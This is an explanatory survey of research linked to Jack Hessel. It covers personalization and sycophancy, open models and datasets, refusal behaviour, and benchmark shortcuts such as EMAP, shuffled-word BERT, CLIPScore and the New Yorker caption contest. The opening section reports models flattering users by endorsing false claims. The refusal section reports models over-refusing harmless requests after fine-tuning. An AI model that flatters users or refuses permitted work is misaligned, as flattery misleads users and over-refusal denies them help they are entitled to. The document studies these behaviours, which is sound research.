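There is now good evidence that personalization increases flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Adding a matching one-paragraph user profile before the question raised the rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, including by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more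 agreement with users.

Those results concern user profiles in the prompt, which a merged model doesn't need. Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is closer to how Soups works. They trained a small Llama model with a judge whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or empathy. For all 20 values tested, emphasis produced more inappropriate agreement, by 2.95 points on average and 5.98 for supportiveness. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and with randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, Jang and colleagues trained one of their policies to answer "like a close friend", which might encourage flattery, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

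Gârbacea replies with "bounded personalization", in which style, tone, length and level of expertise may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. She adds that a single averaged model also has a narrowing effect, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The boundary is sensible, and most of the Soups preferences fall on the permitted side. But stating the boundary isn't enough to enforce it, because training for supportiveness, which looks like a matter of tone, changed which false claims the model let pass. Developers would have to test accuracy and agreement for each combination they offer, which is harder when there are a thousand.

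### Open models and data

Personalized Soups depended on other people's open releases, several of which Hessel worked on. Tülu-7B came from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), in which Yizhong Wang, Hamish Ivison, Hessel and colleagues compared 12 instruction datasets on models of up to 65 billion parameters. Different datasets improved different skills. Worked reasoning examples, for instance, helped most with arithmetic, and code examples with programming. No single dataset or mixture was best at everything, but a mixture of human-written and machine-written data had the best average. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-4's preferences among models and the number of distinct tokens in their answers. This is a reason to trust the crowdworkers over GPT-4 where the two disagree about Soups. AI2 has continued the Tülu line, and Zhang and colleagues tested their method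 on two later versions.

WildChat, by Wenting Zhao, Xiang Ren, Hessel and colleagues (2024), records what people ask a chatbot. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website, without registration, to anyone who first agreed to let them collect and share the conversations. The collection grew from 570,000 conversations to about a million by the final version of the paper. Automatic detectors flagged about 10% of user messages and 7% of replies as toxic. The toxic messages make the data useful for safety research, but the data is a poor estimate of ordinary use, because free anonymous access probably attracts people with something to hide. Users also can't consent on behalf of a colleague whose email they paste in. A 2025 release, WildChat-4.8M, added newer models. Its public version has about 3.2 million conversations and leaves out the toxic ones, which researchers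 must request separately.

OLMo (2024) is more open than most "open" models, whose developers publish little beyond the weights (the trained parameters). AI2 released a 7-billion-parameter model together with its training data, training and evaluation code, and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. On his homepage, Hessel called it "one of the biggest+most open LLMs in the world". AI2 argues that this openness helps science. Researchers can use the data to check whether a model reasoned out an answer or repeated one from its training data, and to trace a bias to its source. They can use the code and checkpoints to build on the work without spending the money and electricity to repeat it.

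The argument against open release is that nobody can recall a released model, and anyone with modest resources can train away its refusals. The OLMo paper concedes that people may use the model to do harm. It replies that openness also speeds up research on preventing harm, and that comparable models were already public, so a stricter license would have removed little risk. That was convincing for a small model in 2024, but it becomes less so as open models improve, because at some point a release does add a new capability. The objection applies mainly to releasing weights. Once those are public, the data and code help researchers much more than they help most misusers. AI2 has continued to release its models in full. It published Olmo 3 in November 2025, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and the data for each stage of training, and had an updated 32-billion-parameter version, Olmo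 3.1, by the start of 2026.

Hessel also worked on open resources for models that handle images. Multimodal C4 (2023), which he co-led with Wanrong Zhu, is a public corpus of web documents with more than 500 million images placed among the text. OpenFlamingo (2023), an open reconstruction of DeepMind's Flamingo model, was trained partly on that corpus and averaged 80% to 89% of Flamingo's performance.

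*The Art of Saying No* (2024), by Faeze Brahman, Sachin Kumar, Hessel and colleagues, is about when a model should decline a user's request. Besides dangerous requests, it covers questions with false premises or missing information, tasks the model has no means of doing, questions nobody can answer, and questions that treat the model as a person, such as what it had for lunch. The right response is often a correction or a clarifying question rather than a flat refusal. On a test of about 1,000 such requests, GPT-4 wrongly complied with as many as 30% in some categories. Further training on good examples helped, but ordinary fine-tuning made models refuse harmless requests and lose general ability. Training with LoRA, as Jang and colleagues did for Soups, gave a better balance.

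## Testing what models understand

GPT-4 and human judges picked different winners in the Personalized Soups experiments, so a score depends partly on who gives it. It also depends on whether a model can do well without the skill the test is meant to measure. In 2016, a method that ignored the pictures did well on an early test of answering questions about pictures. Several of Hessel's papers look for such shortcuts, and others try to build tests without them.

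### Do text and image work together?

A complex model that can relate text to images often beats a simple one that can't. Researchers used to take this as evidence that the complex model was relating them. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, showed that this doesn't follow. Their method, EMAP, takes a trained model's scores and removes whatever depends on the combination of text and image. What remains is a score for the text plus a score for the image:

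$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

Here $f(t,v)$ is the model's score for text $t$ with image $v$, and $N$ is the number of examples. The first term averages a text's score over all the images, and the second averages an image's score over all the texts. Both contain the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. The method runs the model on every text with every image, so 500 examples require 250,000 runs.

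Suppose a model gives matching pairs +1 and mismatched pairs −1:

| | Photo of a cat | Photo of a dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My cat" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "My dog" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The projection is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for all four pairs, so it loses all the information in the model's scores. It would not change the scores of a model that adds 2 points for a cheerful caption and 1 for a sunny photo. That model gives a cheerful caption with a sunny photo 3 points, and the projection is also 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.

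Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on two question-answering datasets whose designers had balanced them so that neither the question nor the picture alone is enough to find the answer. Under EMAP, the accuracy of LXMERT, a model trained on images and text together, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. EMAP therefore detects interactions between text and image when a model uses them.

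They then turned to seven tasks based on ordinary social media posts, including the popularity task from Hessel's 2017 paper on Reddit. On six of them, projecting the best model changed its score by less than half a point. In judging the sentiment of tweets, for example, the best model scored 80.9%, its projection 80.7% and a simple additive model 76.1%. Nearly all of the best model's advantage over the additive one therefore came from patterns within the text or within the image, although the gap alone would suggest interaction between the two. The projection lowered the score noticeably (by 2.4 points out of 53.4) only on the seventh task, which concerns how a tweet's text relates to its picture.

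Text and image may interact in these posts, and the models of 2020 may have had too little data to learn how. Hessel and Lee note that EMAP describes one model on one dataset. They also show that with one yes-or-no feature for the text and one for the image, a sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules. It fails only on "same" and "different", which is the cat-and-dog example. When they sampled over five million random rules with three features on each side, a sum could reproduce none of them. So if a model's score doesn't drop under the projection, that score is poor evidence that the model can reason across text and image.

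### Shuffled words

In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, Hessel and Schofield (2021) asked a similar question about grammar. BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words. Hessel and Schofield shuffled the words of every input, turning "the movie was great" into "movie the great was", then fine-tuned and tested BERT on the shuffled text. They used nine tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding at the time.

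Shuffling lowered most scores surprisingly little. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.2% at deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and from 92.6% to 86.7% at judging the sentiment of film reviews. The exception was telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, where the score fell from 50.7 to 14.3 on a scale where 0 is chance. On a diagnostic set, BERT also lost its ability to handle double negatives.

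Unlike EMAP, this experiment trains a new model, so it shows how much of the score is available without word order, but not whether the ordinary BERT ignores word order. *Out of Order* (2020) cites evidence that BERT does use it. In an earlier experiment, shuffling the context cut BERT's accuracy at predicting missing words by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.

The high scores may reflect how much information words carry without their order, not only a weakness in the models. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that an unordered set of recent words helps GPT-2 predict the next word almost as much as the ordered text does, and calls this "as much a result about language" as about models. A person could probably guess the sentiment of "movie the great was" too. If a model scores nearly as well on shuffled text as on ordered text, the test can't show that it understands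 sentences, so Hessel and Schofield recommend reporting the shuffled score as a baseline. They also saw a practical use for their result, since copyright can prevent a digital library from releasing its books but allow it to release word counts, which BERT can still use to classify texts.

### CLIPScore

Tests of image captioning had a different problem. Overlap metrics such as CIDEr penalize a good caption that uses different words from the human-written ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, compared the caption with the picture instead. They used CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images to turn a picture into a vector $v$ and a caption into a vector $c$ that point in similar directions if the two belong together:

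$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The cosine could in theory reach 1, but in practice it ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying it by 2.5 spreads most scores between 0 and 1. For example, a caption with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.75.

On a standard set of expert ratings, CLIPScore's agreement with people was 51.2, on a scale where 100 means the same ordering of captions and 0 means no relation. CIDEr reached 43.9 and SPICE, another older metric, reached 44.9, although both used several human captions for comparison. CLIPScore beat the best earlier metric, which also used the picture, by only about one point. To check that CLIP hadn't memorized the test images, the researchers collected 250 of their own photos that had never been online. CLIPScore picked the caption that most of them preferred 86% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 93% of the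 time.

CLIPScore fails where a good caption goes beyond what is visible. People found captions written with a personality more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time, but CLIPScore rated the plain description higher 80% of the time. On *New York Times* photos, it matched raters' choice between two captions in 65% of cases, against 93% for the overlap metric METEOR. A photo of a dining room, for example, can't show that the Junior League of New York is touring the house. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to CLIPScore, because raters had to pick the caption closer to the published one, which METEOR uses in its scoring and CLIPScore doesn't.

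Hessel and colleagues suggested using the score as a reward, and ESPER soon did this with CLIP. A system trained this way has to be evaluated with a different measure, for the same reason that Quark's toxicity results needed human ratings.

CLIPScore is still in use. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the metrics for descriptions of traffic, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) assesses it on captions in several languages. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) addresses two of its limitations: it gives a single score without identifying which word is wrong or indicating how far to trust the score. Using it for traffic may be risky, because a description that puts a cyclist on the wrong side of the car is worse than none, and vision-language models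 struggle with spatial relations, as Hessel and his co-authors reported in a 2023 paper led by Amita Kamath.

### Beyond describing pictures

Three other benchmarks that Hessel co-wrote test what models can work out from a picture. Sherlock (2022) tests whether models can infer probable facts that a picture doesn't show, using clues people marked in about 103,000 images. The best model, a version of CLIP, beat the baselines but fell well short of human agreement.

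WHOOPS! (2023) consists of images made to defy common sense, such as Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. The hardest task is to explain what is odd about them. Models at the time performed worse than people.

VisIT-Bench (2023) tests how well models follow 592 varied instructions about images. GPT-4 produced reference answers from human-written descriptions of the images, and the best model's answers beat these reference answers in only 27% of comparisons.

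### The New Yorker study

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Editors pick three finalists, often from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. One cartoon showed enormous coffee mugs, and its winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" To get the joke, a reader has to notice how big the mugs are and realize how much milk they would take.

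In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2023) turned 704 of these contests into three tasks. In matching, the model chooses which of five captions belongs to a cartoon, and the wrong options are finalists from other weeks. In ranking, it has to tell a highly rated caption from a less successful one for the same cartoon. In the third, it explains why a caption is funny.

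Some models took the cartoon image as input, while others took human-written descriptions of the setting, the scene and what was unusual about it, along with relevant Wikipedia links. One version of the ranking task used the preferences of the voting crowd, and another used those of the magazine's editors.

| | Matching | Ranking (crowd) | Ranking (editors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
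| Caption only, no cartoon | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| CLIP, from pixels | 62.3% | 57.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4, from descriptions | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People, from the cartoon | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

In matching, the best model that saw the cartoon reached 62%, against 94% for people. GPT-4, which was given descriptions of the cartoons instead, scored much higher than that model, which suggests that seeing was a large part of the difficulty. But the descriptions also included what was odd about the scene, which is often a large part of the joke, so they gave GPT-4 more than the visual details.

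The second row shows the kind of check EMAP encourages. A model that never saw the cartoon did no better than chance on the matching task, so that task requires combining text and image. But the same model predicted the editors' choices as well as people did. Editors apparently like certain kinds of sentence, and a model can learn which ones without knowing what the cartoon shows.

The human figures come from two of the authors and one person familiar with the project, so they probably overstate how well an average reader would do.

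Crowdworkers compared GPT-4's explanations, based on the descriptions, with human ones for 130 cartoons. They preferred the human explanation in 67.7% of cases. All three raters chose the human explanation for 39 cartoons and GPT-4's for only 8. GPT-4's explanations usually lost because they misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople sitting in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one says, "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4's explanation identified the hole as the modern architecture.

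Hessel wrote most of the more than 650 human explanations himself after crowdworkers' attempts proved unsatisfactory, according to Neuroscience News' *Can Robots Crack a Joke?*, which carries a Cornell press release. The explanations averaged 60 words, and he remarked that 650 doesn't sound like many in machine learning "until you start writing them out." GPT-4 was therefore compared mainly with one careful writer, and the dataset left out jokes he hadn't understood, so ordinary readers might have done worse.

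### Which gaps have closed

In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same matching and ranking tasks, this time with the image as input. They added two ranking tests from earlier work. The first compares a top-ten caption with one ranked around 1,000th, and the second, which is harder, compares captions ranked around 30th and 300th.

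| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 vs. 1,000th | 30th vs. 300th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3% | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Vural and colleagues' largest model | 69.3% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| 21 non-experts | 53.0% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert captionist | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

In matching, o3 did about as well from the picture as GPT-4 had from descriptions. It scored far above the non-experts but below the expert and the people in the 2023 study. Much stronger models have come out since o3's release in 2025, so the remaining gap may already have closed.

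Vural and colleagues trained their own model on captionists' writing and worked examples of reasoning about cartoons, then used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. They credit the reasoning they taught it, but the results for their smallest model suggest that rewarding correct answers and the right format was enough to improve matching. Those rewards raised its matching score from 49.0% to 60.7%. The score was 59.7% when they added rewards from a language model that judged how well the reasoning fitted the picture and how well it was written. The added rewards did raise its ranking score, from 58.0% to 64.4%.

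The gap in ranking had already closed on one version of the task. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 caption pairs labeled with the crowd's verdicts. Its accuracy at telling top-ten captions from those ranked around 1,000th rose from 67.3% to 82.4%. Five well-known experts averaged 78%, and the best, former *New Yorker* cartoon editor Bob Mankoff, scored 85%. The model worked from descriptions that people had checked and corrected, while the experts saw the cartoons and judged only 50 pairs of this type. Prompting the model to imagine being a typical reader of the magazine hardly helped.

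Models' explanations have also improved. An expert judged that over 85% of the explanations by o1-preview, a 2024 model, captured the humor. But the expert didn't compare them with human explanations, so it isn't clear whether the human ones would still be preferred two times out of three.

Test builders have responded with harder versions. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that GPT-4 Turbo got about 70% of caption pairs right, so it asks models to find the one top-ten caption in a set where the others ranked around 1,000th. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) say in *AGC-Bench*, a survey and benchmark of machine creativity, that the evaluation of humor has consolidated around tasks like the caption contest. This makes the field depend heavily on one magazine's sense of humor, which Hessel and colleagues themselves call a narrow slice.

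### What a high score means

In a 2023 Cornell interview carried by Neuroscience News, Hessel said that researchers check for understanding by building tests, but that once a model beats people on a test, one can still ask whether it truly understands. He called it "a defensible position" to say that no machine can, "because understanding is a human thing." But he added that "whether the machine understands or not, it's still impressive how well they do."

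If understanding is human by definition, test scores can't show whether a model understands. The opposite view is that we judge other people's understanding by what they can do, so we should credit a model with understanding jokes if it matches, ranks and explains them as well as people do. This view depends on how good the tests are, and most of the useful disagreement is about the tests.

One worry is that a model may remember winning captions, which are public, from seeing them next to their cartoons. Vural and colleagues mention that OpenAI has a partnership with the magazine's publisher, though they say this doesn't imply that it trained on the captions. Memory is unlikely to fully explain models' scores. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), which introduces a test of whether models can identify what makes a cartoon funny, reports that scores on it correlate well with scores on other reasoning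 benchmarks.

Researchers also disagree about whether taste is part of understanding. Zhou and colleagues noted that models could explain jokes well and still rank them badly, and they argue that real creative understanding requires learning what particular groups of people like. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* treats getting a joke and sharing an audience's taste as separate abilities and criticizes the 2023 tasks for mixing them.

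The human results support treating matching and ranking as separate tests. The expert captionist matched every cartoon correctly but picked the crowd's favorite in only 40% of the hardest pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. That low score doesn't suggest that the expert misunderstood the jokes. A model's ranking score is likewise better evidence of how well it has learned an audience's taste than of how well it understands humor. That taste is also an average, so some readers won't share it.
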